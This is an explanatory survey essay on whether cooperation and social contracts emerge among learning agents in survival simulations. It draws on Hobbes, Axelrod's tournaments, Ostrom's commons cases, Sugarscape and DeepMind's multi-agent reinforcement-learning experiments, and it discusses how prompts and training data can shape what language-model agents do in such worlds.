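# Whether cooperation and social contracts emerge on their own among learning agents competing to survive

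## The question and the terms needed to answer it

In computer simulations of survival, software agents share a small world where food, energy or work is scarce, and they can help or harm one another. Researchers use these simulations to run repeatable experiments on an old question of political philosophy. If self-interested individuals start with no common authority, will they come to cooperate, hold one another to shared rules and set up something like a government without outside pressure?

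*Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes one such world. Nine agents start with ten units of land and two units of food each, and every agent eats one unit of food a day. On its turn, an agent can farm its land, offer a trade, give something away or try to rob a neighbour. If robbery is common early in a *run* (one complete execution of a simulation from its starting state) and rare by the end, the robbery count alone doesn't show why. The agents may have found that robbery loses them more than it gains, they may have agreed to stop robbing each other, or the researchers may have built the world so that almost no other outcome was possible.

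Much of this work draws on an argument by Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher. Hobbes described a *state of nature*, which is life without any common authority. He argued that people could leave it through a *social contract*, an agreement to accept limits on their freedom in return for security or other shared benefits. Everyone then submits to a single authority, the *sovereign*.

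### Social dilemmas and shared resources

Suppose two neighbours, A and B, each decide whether to leave the other's food store alone (cooperate) or raid it (defect). The payoffs are units of food, with A's listed first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by raiding. If B raids, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by raiding. Each agent does better by raiding whatever the other does, so two agents who reason correctly end up with 1 each when they could have had 3. This is a *social dilemma*, a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone acts selfishly than if everyone cooperates. The version in the table is the Prisoner's Dilemma.

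Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, give the general test for a social dilemma. The four payoffs, with their values from the table, are R (both cooperate, 3), P (both defect, 1), T (the temptation to defect on a cooperator, 5) and S (what the exploited cooperator gets, 0). In a social dilemma, R > P, R > S, and 2R > T + S. The last condition means that steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other (6 against 5). There must also be a reason to defect, which can be greed (T > R) or fear (P > S).

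The Prisoner's Dilemma has both greed and fear. Chicken has only greed, and the Stag Hunt has only fear, because an agent there would cooperate if it could be sure of its partner. This difference matters for anything resembling a government. If agents raid only out of fear, a believable promise may reassure them enough to stop. A greedy agent will break the promise unless it loses something by doing so.

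The table also assumes that A and B are alike, but agents in a survival world rarely are. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) writes the conditions separately for each agent. An agent strong enough to do better when everyone fights than when everyone keeps the peace does not meet the condition that R exceeds P, so it faces no dilemma.

In most simulations, agents walk, turn, harvest and attack over hundreds of steps, and no single action amounts to cooperating. Leibo and colleagues therefore apply the words "cooperate" and "defect" to whole policies. A policy is an agent's rule for choosing an action based on what it observes. Researchers pick a measure, such as how often an agent attacks, and set cut-offs that separate cooperative policies from defecting ones. They then match the policies against each other, enter the long-run rewards in a table like the one above, and check whether the entries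 pass the test. Any report of cooperation in such a simulation therefore depends on a measure and cut-offs that researchers chose, and both are worth checking.

In many of these worlds, the dilemma comes from a *common-pool resource*, which is hard to keep others from using and which shrinks as each user takes from it. Groundwater is an example. Any farmer above it can dig a well, and each litre pumped is no longer available to the neighbours. A farmer who pumps more benefits right away, while the loss comes later and is shared by everyone.

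### Conventions, norms and institutions

A *convention* is a shared way of acting that each person follows because the others do, such as driving on the right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives David Hume's example of two men in a rowing boat who fall into the same stroke without ever agreeing to. The philosopher David Lewis tied conventions to coordination problems, in which people want to match one another and there are several good ways to do so. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes Lewis's 1969 account as arguably still the standard view, and illustrates it with greetings, where bowing and shaking hands both work as long as the group settles on one.

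Conventions are an easier problem than social dilemmas because nobody gains by abandoning a convention alone. A driver who switches to the left while everyone else keeps to the right risks a collision. In the social dilemma shown in the payoff table, however, an agent that abandons mutual cooperation alone raises its payoff from 3 to 5. Evidence that agents can settle on a common word or side of the road is therefore weak evidence that they can stop robbing one another.

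A *norm* is a shared standard of behaviour, and those who break it face disapproval or punishment. In a camp that shares its meat, for example, others criticise a hunter who eats alone. A *sanction* is a penalty that one agent imposes on another for its behaviour, such as a fine or a refusal to trade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) warns against inferring norms from behaviour alone. People brush their teeth every morning, but not because they expect others to. A norm can also be in force when hardly anyone visibly follows it. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that starving hunters among the Ik went out alone to avoid sharing their prey, which makes sense only if the duty to share still had some influence on them.

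An *institution* is a lasting set of rules or offices that shapes what agents can do or get later, such as a water board that allots each farm its share. North (1991), in *Institutions*, defines the term more broadly as all "humanly devised constraints", including taboos and customs as well as constitutions and property rights. That definition already counts a norm as an institution, so the narrower sense is more useful here. Simulations raise a further difficulty, because the programmer may have devised the constraints that the agents live under.

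Researchers often also measure inequality with the *Gini coefficient*, which runs from 0 (all agents hold the same amount) towards 1 (one agent holds everything). Four agents with 5 units of food each score 0. If one of the four holds all 20 units, the score is 0.75, and the maximum gets close to 1 only in a large population. A low score doesn't necessarily mean the agents are doing well, since they would also score 0 if each had only one day's food.

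### How the agents decide and learn

A *reinforcement learner* changes its behaviour by trial and error to collect more reward, which is a number that the designers attach to events such as picking an apple. In the worlds of Leibo and colleagues, each agent has a small neural network that takes in the squares around it and estimates the long-run reward from each of eight actions. At the start of training, the agent acts at random. By the end, it takes a random action about one time in ten and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. Suppose that the agent's estimate for stepping forward is 2, the step earns a reward of 1, and the agent estimates that 3 more will follow from its new position. Future reward counts for 1% less with each step of delay, so the corrected figure is 1 + 0.99 × 3 = 3.97. Training then adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that fix its behaviour)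 so that the estimate for stepping forward rises from 2 towards 3.97. Training in one game ran for 40 million steps, or about 40,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each. Each agent treats the other as part of the environment and does not reason about how the other learns.

The 1% discount per step affects how agents treat shared resources. A reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its value, and one 500 steps away for less than 1%. However well it learns, an agent with that setting has almost no reason to spare a tree for a reward 500 steps away.

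A *language-model agent* uses a large language model to make each decision, given a prompt, a memory and a list of actions. Dai and colleagues' program sends the model (gpt-3.5-turbo, now an old one) a description of the world, the agent's traits and holdings, the actions open to it, and a log of the last 30 events involving it. The model returns an action and a reason. One log entry records that the agent tried to rob agent 4, who resisted, and that it lost and dropped in social position. The program includes that entry the next time it calls the model, which may choose differently because of it. Such agents usually "learn" only through changes to the text in their memory, while the model's weights stay the same. Erasing the log would therefore erase what the agent had learned, whereas a trained reinforcement learner would keep what it learned in its weights.

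*Survival pressure* is the threat that an agent drops out of the world when its food or energy runs out. It also affects the two kinds of agent differently. A reinforcement learner that drops out loses all the reward it would have collected, and training adjusts its behavior in response. A language-model agent typically reads in its prompt that it needs food to live, and how hard it tries to stay alive depends on how the model interprets that statement.

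### Where the cooperation may have come from

Most of the disagreement depends on what "spontaneous" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes social norms as the unplanned result of people's interaction, like a grammar. In a simulation, "unplanned" could mean that no agent planned the outcome or that no designer did. Here, an outcome is spontaneous if it arose from the agents' own learning or interaction, without the designer rewarding, instructing or enforcing it. A tax that agents debate and vote in can therefore be spontaneous, even though the agents planned it. Spontaneity is probably always a matter of degree, because someone has to choose which actions are available, and agents without a "trade" action can't trade.

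Ten agents around an orchard might, by the end of a run, have gone a hundred days without a robbery. The designer may already have built this cooperation into the setup, knowingly or not, in any of four places.

Peace among the agents may come from the rewards their designers chose. If the designers take five points off an agent each time it robs, a reinforcement learner will learn to stop robbing, much as it would learn to walk around a pit. A gentler method is to reward joint success. In Wolfpack, Leibo and colleagues' hunting game, a wolf that is close by when its partner catches the prey shares in the reward, and the designers set the size of that reward.

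It may come from a *built-in rule* that the simulation's software enforces whatever the agents decide. For example, the program might block any robbery between agents who have once shaken hands. Dai and colleagues' simulation has such a rule: an agent that gives in to a robber becomes that robber's subordinate, and subordinates cannot refuse their superior's later demands.

When the agents are language models, cooperation may come from their instructions. A prompt containing the words "you value peace with your neighbours" tends to produce agents who talk and act accordingly. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), a critical review of social simulations with language models, cites a fake-news study whose prompt told the agents to show confirmation bias. The review does not treat every such instruction as a fault. A study can fairly make most agents selfish to learn how selfish agents behave, but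 not to learn how agents behave in general.

Even if the prompt doesn't mention peace, the agents' peaceful behaviour may come from the training text. The model was trained on Hobbes, many discussions of overgrazed commons, and textbook game theory, so it may respond to the orchard by writing what sensible people do in such passages. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that an observer cannot tell this apart from agents working out a convention for themselves. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), by the researchers they criticised, responds that contaminated training data is a fair worry but does not rule out genuinely emergent dynamics in a population.

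The reply has a point about conventions, because a model may know that groups settle on one word and still be unable to know which word this group will choose. The same defence applies less easily to social dilemmas, where textbooks already give the answer, which is to take less and not to raid.

The orchard's log shows zero robberies in all four cases. To tell the cases apart, researchers have to remove the suspected cause and run the world again. They can drop the penalty and retrain, switch off the rule, or delete the sentence from the prompt. If there are still no robberies, that cause was not needed. Reinforcement learners that start from random weights have no training text or prompt, so only the reward and the rules need checking. Training text is the hardest cause to test, because researchers can't easily remove the influence of Hobbes from a trained model. Barrie and Törnberg consider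 the problem intractable without strict control over the training data.

The problem is common. *The PIMMUR Principles* audited 576 simulation studies with the help of six recent language models. The models rated 50.6% of the instructions as steering the agents more than necessary, and they correctly guessed the simulation's purpose in 65.2% of cases. Among studies of public goods and common-pool resources that gave enough detail to judge, only 10.5% hid their purpose from most of the models. The steering figure is uncertain because the models agreed only moderately with human judges and tended to flag harmless personality descriptions. A model that can identify an experiment when asked also does not necessarily use that knowledge while playing. Still, readers have reason to check the prompts before accepting a claim that behavior is "emergent".

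### Three claims that need different evidence

"The agents learned to cooperate" can mean that they stopped fighting, followed a shared norm, or made a social contract and kept it.

The easiest claim to establish is that agents stopped fighting, because it only requires counting attacks per living agent. But this doesn't show that the agents are cooperating or have formed a social contract, since fighting also stops when food becomes plentiful, when the weak have all died, or when one agent owns everything worth stealing.

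A norm requires expectations as well as behaviour. In the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people prefer to follow a norm provided they believe that others follow it and that others think it ought to be followed. Researchers can't tell whether agents have such expectations just because the orchard is peaceful. They could find out by adding a newcomer who robs and watching whether agents who lost nothing themselves react. Norms can also sustain violence, as blood revenge does.

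A social contract also requires terms, acceptance by the parties they bind, and compliance even when a party would gain by breaking them. Philosophers have long disputed how explicit the acceptance must be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Locke allowed for tacit agreement, in which things stand as if people had agreed, although they never did. Applying this idea to simulations is risky, because almost any stable pattern can look like a tacit contract to someone hoping to find one.

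Hume's objection to Hobbes is more basic. Promising is itself a convention, so people in a pure state of nature, who would not yet have that convention, could not contract their way out. Simulated agents can make agreements only because something has already supplied the practice. Language models learn it from their training text, while designers generally have to give reinforcement learners without a language an action that counts as agreeing. If the software also makes every agreement permanent, the agents may have chosen to enter it, but their compliance afterwards is not evidence that they would have kept their word without enforcement.

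## From Hobbes to computer tournaments and human experiments

### Hobbes's argument

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes starts from the claim that people are roughly equal. He grants that some are stronger or cleverer than others, but says even the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting or by joining with others in the same danger. He argues that people of similar ability have similar hopes, so when two of them want the same thing and can't both have it, they become enemies. Anyone who sows a good field should expect others to band together to take the crop, and perhaps the farmer's life or freedom too.

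Distrust makes this worse. Someone content with a small field can't be sure that the neighbours are content with theirs, so the safest course is to strike first and keep gaining power until nobody else is a threat. Hobbes lists three causes of quarrel: competition (people attack for gain), distrust, which he calls "diffidence" (they attack for safety), and glory (they attack for reputation). Competition and distrust correspond to greed and fear in the payoff table, which has no counterpart for glory.

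Hobbes uses "war" to mean any period in which people are known to be willing to fight. He compares it to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a single shower. Nobody farms, builds or ships goods in such a period, because nobody can count on keeping the results. Simulated agents that never rob each other could therefore still be at war in this sense, and how much they plant or build may be a better sign of peace than how rarely they rob.

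Fear of death and the hope of a comfortable life give people a motive to leave this condition, and they can reason their way to terms. Each gives up the right to take anything, provided that the others do the same. Nobody is obliged to do so alone, since that would leave them open to attack. But Hobbes writes that "nothing is more easily broken than a man's word", and people keep their promises only if they fear the consequences of breaking them. In his seventeenth chapter, he therefore has everyone agree with everyone else to authorise one person or assembly to act for them all, with enough force to punish whoever breaks the peace.

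Suppose the sovereign takes 3 units of food from anyone who raids. In the payoff table, raiding a cooperator then yields 5 − 3 = 2, less than the 3 from cooperating, and raiding a raider yields 1 − 3 = −2, less than the 0 from being robbed. Cooperation is now the better choice whatever the other does. Economists have since restated the argument in terms of equilibrium, a state in which nobody gains by changing only their own choice. *Anarchy in the Laboratory* (Duffy and Kim, 2003) describes theory on when anarchy is an equilibrium and when a "dictator" who makes collective choices can move the economy to a better equilibrium.

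Hobbes's argument depends on its first step, that agents are roughly equal, because an agent that nobody could kill, even in its sleep, would have little reason to submit to anyone.

### Order without a sovereign

David Hume thought people could cooperate a great deal without a sovereign. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he describes two farmers whose corn ripens on different days. Each would gain from the other's help, but neither trusts the other to return the favour, so neither helps and both lose their harvests. If they expect to deal with each other year after year, though, each has a selfish reason to help now, since it brings help later. Hume explained respect for property in a similar way. He thought it grows slowly, as people repeatedly experience the inconvenience of taking each other's possessions.

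The political scientist Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) collects real cases of common-pool resources that users had managed themselves, some for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 barred villagers from sending more cows to the shared alpine pasture than they could feed over the winter. A local official fined those who exceeded the limit and kept half of each fine. At Alanya in Turkey, fishers drew lots each September for named fishing spots and then moved one spot along every day, so that everyone got a turn at the best ones. The rule took little effort to enforce, because the fisher assigned to a good spot each day was there to defend it.

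Ostrom found that long-lived arrangements tended to make clear who could use the resource, give users a say in the rules, make monitors answer to the users, and start with small penalties that rose for repeat offenders. She also described communities that failed. Her cases are strong evidence against the idea that only a central authority or private ownership can save a commons. They are weaker evidence against Hobbes, since most of these villages lay inside states that would have stopped villagers from killing each other.

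### When tit for tat holds

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod turned Hume's point about repeated dealings into a computer experiment. He invited researchers to submit programs that would play the Prisoner's Dilemma against one another repeatedly, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Fourteen programs entered the first tournament and 62 the second. Tit for tat, which cooperates on the first move and then copies its partner's previous move, won both. It never outscores the partner it is playing, but it won on total points by getting many different partners to cooperate.

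The mathematics behind this result is short. Let *w* be the probability that two players meet for another round. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout, and each expects

R + wR + w²R + … = R/(1 − w).

Could a player do better against tit for tat by defecting? Tit for tat remembers only the last move, so a player who gains by defecting once will gain by doing the same thing whenever the same situation returns. That leaves two patterns to check. A player who always defects gets T once and P ever after, and this is no improvement if

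R/(1 − w) ≥ T + wP/(1 − w), which simplifies to w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

A player who alternates between defecting and cooperating gets T, S, T, S and so on, which is no improvement if

R/(1 − w) ≥ (T + wS)/(1 − w²), which simplifies to w ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

Tit for tat is stable if *w* is at least as large as both thresholds. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the thresholds are 2/4 and 2/3, so the chance of meeting again must be at least 2/3, which means an average of at least three rounds. At *w* = 0.6, a player facing tit for tat can expect 7.5 points from always cooperating and 6.5 from always defecting, but about 7.8 from alternating between defection and cooperation, so tit for tat is no longer stable.

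In a survival world, *w* depends on whether both partners stay alive. If there is a 40% chance each round that one of them starves, *w* is 0.6 even if neither ever moves away. Harsher scarcity should therefore make reciprocity harder to sustain, at least if the payoffs stay the same. A known final day also makes cooperation harder to sustain, because a player loses nothing by defecting on that day and so has no reason to cooperate the day before either.

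The condition covers only whether tit for tat can last once everyone plays it, not whether cooperation will start. Constant defection is stable too, since a lone tit-for-tat player among defectors is exploited in the first round of every match and never makes up the loss. Axelrod argued that cooperators can get started in a small cluster. At *w* = 0.9, a tit-for-tat player expects to score 30 against another tit-for-tat player and 9 against a defector, while defectors score 10 against each other. Tit-for-tat players therefore do better than the defectors if more than 1 in 21 of their matches, about 5%, are with each other.

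Axelrod also drew advice from the tournaments: start by cooperating, don't envy your partner's score, punish defection and then forgive. The philosopher Eckhart Arnold thinks most of this advice depends on the details of the tournament. His *Simulation Models of the Evolution of Cooperation as Proofs of Logical Possibilities* (2013) describes what happens if the starting population contains all 26 strategies simple enough to run on two internal states. The winner is GRIM, which cooperates until its partner defects and then never cooperates again. A strategy called ENVY, which defects at least as often as its partner, usually does about as well as tit for tat and copes better with random disturbances.

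Cooperation does not always require players to keep meeting the same partner. In a simulation by Rudolf Schüßler, players can leave a partner at any time. Honest pairs stay together, so a cheat who exploits a partner and leaves finds mostly other cheats to play with next.

Arnold (2015), in *How Models Fail*, makes one exception, for the stability of tit for tat, because Axelrod proved it mathematically. This exception seems right, because the inequality follows from its assumptions whichever programs enter, whereas "be forgiving" was a generalisation from the programs that people happened to send in.

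### Punishing those who don't punish

In a large group, a player who responds to one cheater by refusing to cooperate also hurts everyone else. In 1986 Axelrod therefore built a "norms game" in which agents could punish individuals. Galan and Izquierdo (2005) reprogrammed the game and give its full rules in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*.

Twenty agents each get one chance per round to defect. A defector gains 3 and each of the other nineteen loses 1, so if everyone defects, each agent scores 3 − 19 = −16 for the round. Each defection has a randomly drawn chance of being seen. An agent who sees it may punish the defector, who then loses 9, while the punisher loses 2. Agents inherit two traits, boldness (how high a risk of being seen they will accept) and vengefulness (how likely they are to punish). After every four rounds, the highest scorers each leave two offspring, the lowest leave none,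 and a few traits mutate.

Punishing lowers an agent's own score while everyone shares the benefit, so agents who leave it to others do better. Vengefulness falls, boldness then rises, and the norm collapses. Axelrod's remedy was a "metanorm" that let agents also punish those who had seen a defection and not punished it. The punisher again lost 2 points and the punished agent lost 9. The metanorm kept defection down in all five of his 100-generation runs.

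Galan and Izquierdo ran the same game 1,000 times for up to a million generations. After 100 generations they saw what Axelrod had seen, with the norm in force in nearly every run. Later it usually collapsed, which they attribute to the norm's own success. When agents are timid, they defect only when hardly anyone will see, so an agent who fails to punish a defection is unlikely to be caught. Vengefulness then no longer benefits an agent and drifts downwards, until bold agents can get away with defecting again.

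The payoffs matter as much as the length of the run. In a single round, an agent could lose 171 points for defecting and 3,078 for failing to punish. Galan and Izquierdo point out that people may grumble at a colleague who comes late to a meeting, but rarely at the others for not complaining. When they cut the losses from metapunishment to a tenth, for both the punisher and the punished, the norm collapsed quickly. Oddly, raising the gain from defecting from 3 to 10 made the norm hold in almost every run, because more frequent defections gave the punishers more practice.

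Another assumption in the design is that one trait governs both punishing defectors and punishing those who don't punish, so an agent can't do one without the other. Galan and Izquierdo doubt that the norm could last without this link. So metanorms can delay a collapse, but Axelrod's game is poor evidence that they prevent one.

### Extortion and loyalty

None of these games has an agent powerful enough to be a sovereign. *A Model for the Emergence of New Political Actors* (Axelrod, 1995) starts instead with actors that threaten each other for tribute. Ten actors, which can be thought of as small states, are arranged in a circle, each with between 300 and 500 units of wealth. Every year the program picks three of them in turn, and each may demand tribute from a weaker neighbour. The neighbour either pays 250 units (or all it has, if that is less) or fights, whichever costs it less. In a fight,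 each side loses a quarter of the other's wealth. If an actor with 400 units fights one with 300, they end up with 325 and 200, so the gap grows from 100 to 125. A harvest then gives every actor 20 units.

A rule about commitment allows extortion to lead to alliances. Two actors' commitment to each other rises by 10 percentage points when one pays the other or they fight on the same side, and falls by 10 when they fight on opposite sides. Committed actors join each other's fights, contributing a share of their wealth equal to their commitment. In the first run, actor 5 attacked actor 4 in year 9 and collected tribute from it in year 10. With actor 4's support, actor 5 took tribute from actor 3 in year 11, and by year 14 all three were fighting actor 2 together.

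Over time the actors formed clusters whose members were at least 50% committed to each other. Axelrod judged these clusters by the standards he would apply to a new state, and they did well. Members acted together against outsiders, the strong protected the weak, and nobody within a cluster fought its strongest member. Starting wealth made no difference to which actors ended up richest. Of the 50 actors across five runs, 14 had more than 10,000 in wealth after 1,000 years, and half of those had begun poorer than average.

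Peace was less dependable. One population had no fights after year 200. In another, the strongest actor joined its weaker partners' conflicts around year 900, and the wars that followed destroyed more than three-quarters of all wealth.

Axelrod correctly notes that he did not program the lack of rebellion, but he did program the loyalty, since an actor that pays under threat automatically becomes more committed to the one threatening it. The model shows that, given this rule, units resembling states can form without anyone agreeing to a contract. It can't explain why a victim of extortion would become loyal. The rule about subordinates in Dai and colleagues' 2024 test of Hobbes raises the same problem.

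### Sugarscape

In the tribute model, an actor can lose everything and still take part the next year, but agents can die in Sugarscape, which Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell described in *Growing Artificial Societies* (1996). Sugarscape was the first widely known survival sandbox, and researchers have since rebuilt it with language models making the decisions.

The world is a grid of 50 by 50 squares with two hills of sugar, which grows back after agents harvest it. Agents differ in how far they can see and how much sugar they burn per turn. Each turn, an agent looks along the four directions of the grid, moves to the free square with the most sugar, gathers the sugar there and burns its set amount. An agent that runs out of sugar dies. The agents don't learn, so they follow the same rules for life.

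Inequality appeared without anyone designing it. In one version, where a newcomer with random traits replaced each agent that died, the Gini coefficient rose from about 0.23 to about 0.50. A few agents with good eyesight and small appetites, born near the hills, ended up with much of the sugar.

To study trade, Epstein and Axtell added a second good, spice, and made every agent need both goods. Neighbours traded whenever both would gain. The land could then support more agents, although wealth became more unequal.

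In Sugarscape's combat experiments, the agents belonged to two tribes. An agent could kill a poorer member of the other tribe and take its sugar, unless it could see someone strong enough to take revenge. One tribe could wipe out the other when the winner of a fight could take everything, but when the loot was capped at a small amount, the two sides could go on fighting along a front for a long time. Agents never attacked their own tribe, but only because the rules didn't allow it. Sugarscape therefore shows a good deal about how scarcity affects wealth and population, but very little about whether agents would come to stop fighting.

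### Testing the models on people

Arnold's wider complaint is that hardly anyone checks such models against the world. *What's wrong with social simulations?* (Arnold, 2014) cites a survey of 279 articles with agent-based models, 65% of which had not been completely validated. Cooperation researchers' favourite example of a successful test is a 1987 study by the biologist Manfred Milinski. Sticklebacks swim up to inspect a predator in pairs, and hold back if their partner does. Milinski interpreted this as tit for tat. But a fish may keep pace with its partner because two are safer than one, and after ten years of debate Milinski agreed that the data couldn't settle the matter.

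Arnold contrasts this with Thomas Schelling's model of segregated neighbourhoods, in which households move away when too few of their neighbours are of their own colour. Researchers can ask people when they would move, and the result holds even when their answers change a lot. To apply the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, researchers would need exact payoffs, and nobody knows, for example, how many extra offspring an ape gains from being groomed.

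Axelrod (2005), in *Advancing the Art of Simulation in the Social Sciences*, had already made a more modest case for simulation, calling it a third way of doing science, alongside induction and deduction, and good for finding surprising consequences of simple assumptions. He claimed only an "existence proof" for the tribute model. Arnold accepts that such proofs can be useful, such as when nobody had thought the result possible, but thinks that most simulations in this tradition fall short of that.

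His objection is weaker when the question is about learning agents themselves, because each run is then a direct observation of those agents rather than a model of human history. His concern about fragile results applies just as much.

Economists have simulated the state of nature in experiments where volunteers can produce goods or steal them. Giving people a way to organise doesn't reliably increase cooperation. In one game of production and plunder, participants who could form groups and pool their resources cooperated no more than those who couldn't, and conflict may have been worse.

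Clear property rights may also matter less for bargaining than Hobbes's picture suggests. Bar-Gill and Engel (2016), in *Bargaining in the Absence of Property Rights*, found that such rights had only a limited effect on the outcome's efficiency. However, their participants bargained in a laboratory, where their lives were not at risk.

People also bring habits from outside into the laboratory. *Security of Property as a Public Good* (2012) compares the same kind of theft experiment in Austria, Mexico, Mongolia, South Korea and the United States. How safe property was depended both on the institutions the experimenters provided and on where the participants came from. Those from countries with more trust, or where people felt safer, were more likely to hold back from theft at the start, before they could have learned this from the game, and put more of their resources into production.

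## Reinforcement learners harvesting a shared resource (2017–2023)

Axelrod's programs had only two moves to choose from, so cooperating took no skill. In a landscape, an agent has to learn to find a rival, line up a shot and hit it before it can rob it. To live alongside a rival, it has to learn to move and harvest in a way that leaves enough for both. Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built two games to test whether having to learn such skills affects when agents cooperate. They called these games *sequential social dilemmas*, because cooperating or defecting takes a long sequence of actions. The same change to the agents could make them more aggressive in one game and more cooperative in the other.

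### Scarcity and aggression in Gathering

In Gathering, two agents walk around a small grid and collect apples, each worth a reward of 1. A picked apple grows back after a fixed number of steps. Each agent can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. The researchers varied the regrowth time, to make food plentiful or scarce, and the length of the removal. A hit earns no reward, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself until the other agent returns.

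Leibo and colleagues measured aggression as the number of times the agents fired divided by the time both were in play. After training, agents fired more often when apples were scarce or absences from play were long than when apples were plentiful or absences were short. These differences appeared early in training. When further learning changed the firing rate, it nearly always increased it, so Gathering provides no example of agents that fight at first and later become peaceful.

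The researchers next treated policies learned when apples were plentiful and removals were short as cooperators, and those learned when apples were scarce and removals were long as defectors, and played them against each other. Most of the results that met the test for a social dilemma were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Greed encourages defection because a successful attacker gets all the apples for a time. Fear does too, because a peaceful agent facing an attacker gets no apples, while two attackers tend to take turns removing each other, which gives each some time alone with the apples.

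Tit for tat is more stable when future rounds matter more, but in Gathering the agents that gave more weight to future rewards attacked more. Firing takes time now and helps only later, once the rival has gone, so an impatient agent has less reason to learn it. Patience supports cooperation when an attack brings retaliation later, but in Gathering the main delayed effect of a successful attack was more apples.

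### Wolfpack and the effect of capacity

In Wolfpack, the hunting game with shared rewards, each of the two wolves receives more if both are within a set distance of the prey when one touches it. Raising this bonus or widening the distance led to more joint captures, as expected, since the designers had built in a reward for hunting together. The wolves either met first and then hunted together, or one found the prey and waited beside it until the other arrived.

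Leibo and colleagues also compared two sizes of neural network. Agents with the larger network fired more in Gathering, but hunted together more in Wolfpack. The researchers explain this by how hard each behaviour is to learn. Hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and coordinating a hunt is harder than chasing prey alone. The larger network helped agents learn the harder behaviour, which was fighting in one game and cooperation in the other. This is plausible, but two network sizes in two games can't establish a general rule. The results do count against expecting greater capability alone to make agents more peaceful.

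It is less clear how closely such agents resemble people. *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), a summary for general readers, compares them to the rational individual of economic theory. The technical paper more carefully limits the model to whatever part of cooperation comes from habit rather than conscious deliberation. That seems the better description, since these agents learn only by repetition.

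### The commons game

Apples in Gathering grow back however many the agents take, so the agents can't ruin their food supply. Several of the same researchers soon made regrowth depend on how many apples remain nearby, so that overharvesting could ruin the supply (Perolat, Beattie et al., 2017, *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*).

| Apples within two squares of an empty spot | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait if nothing nearby changes |
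|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Never regrows |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
| More than 4 | 10% | 10 steps |

Taking one apple from a full patch therefore does little harm, but taking the last apple leaves the patch bare for the rest of the episode. Each episode lasts about 1,000 steps, after which the program restores the whole orchard.

Twelve agents harvested apples on the main map, each learning independently from its own reward of 1 per apple. The researchers made the map large enough that a single agent could not strip it, though several together easily could. Each agent could fire a beam that removed anyone in its path for 25 steps. The beam did not directly change either agent's reward, but the target missed its chance to harvest and the attacker spent time aiming.

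The agents could not starve, and those hit by the beam always came back, so the game had scarcity and conflict but no survival pressure in the strict sense.

Perolat and colleagues first trained a single agent on a small map, where an agent moving at random would sometimes pick every apple. The trained agent learned to harvest almost as well as possible without destroying its supply. The learning method can therefore produce restraint when all the losses from overharvesting fall on the agent responsible.

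### Efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace

Perolat and colleagues introduced four measures of the whole group, because one can't tell from a single agent's rewards whether the group is ruining its orchard. Let *N* be the number of agents, *T* the number of steps in an episode, and Rᵢ the total reward of agent *i*. Each measure is an average over episodes.

Efficiency is the number of apples that the group collects per step:

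U = Σᵢ Rᵢ / T

Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, where the double sum compares every agent with every other:

E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)

Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their rewards, where tᵢ is the average for agent *i*:

S = Σᵢ tᵢ / N

Peace is the average number of agents in play at each step:

P = (NT − total steps that agents spend removed) / T

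Suppose two agents collect 9 and 3 apples in an episode of 100 steps. Efficiency is 12/100 = 0.12. Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient. The difference of 6 apples counts once in each direction, so the coefficient is 12/(2 × 2 × 12) = 0.25 and equality is 0.75. If the first agent picks its apples at step 60 on average and the second at step 40, sustainability is 50, about what steady picking throughout the episode would give. If one beam hit removes an agent for 25 steps, peace is (200 − 25)/100 = 1.75, out of a possible 2.

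Each measure can be misleading by itself. Agents that all collect almost nothing can score well on equality. The peace score is based on absences rather than shots, so shots that miss do not lower it.

### Depletion and recovery

For roughly the first 900 episodes, a phase Perolat and colleagues call "naïvety", the agents did little harm. At first they moved at random and picked only the apples they happened to walk onto, so the orchard stayed full and efficiency was near its peak. They gradually learned to head for dense patches. They also found no benefit in the beam and learned not to use it. This raised the peace score, so someone who stopped the experiment here might have reported that the agents had learned to live in peace.

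From about episode 900, the agents had learned to pick so quickly that the apples could not recover. At the worst point, they stripped the orchard about halfway through each episode. They collected less than half as many apples as they had when moving at random. A single agent could not have solved the problem by holding back, because the others would have taken the apples it left.

Recovery began around episode 1,500. Agents learned that when few apples remained, hitting a neighbour kept it from taking them. They then began to fire when apples were less scarce, and eventually even when apples were fairly abundant. Efficiency and sustainability rose to slightly above their original levels, while peace steadily fell.

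The orchard recovered because the agents were fighting. If beam hits keep three of the twelve agents out at any moment, only nine are harvesting, and the apples have more time to grow back. Perolat and colleagues checked this by disabling the beam and retraining the agents. Sustainability was considerably lower, and the agents often used up the apples before the episode ended. The recovery was spontaneous, since the designers neither rewarded firing nor told agents to ration apples, but the agents had not agreed to anything or learned to spare apples for one another.

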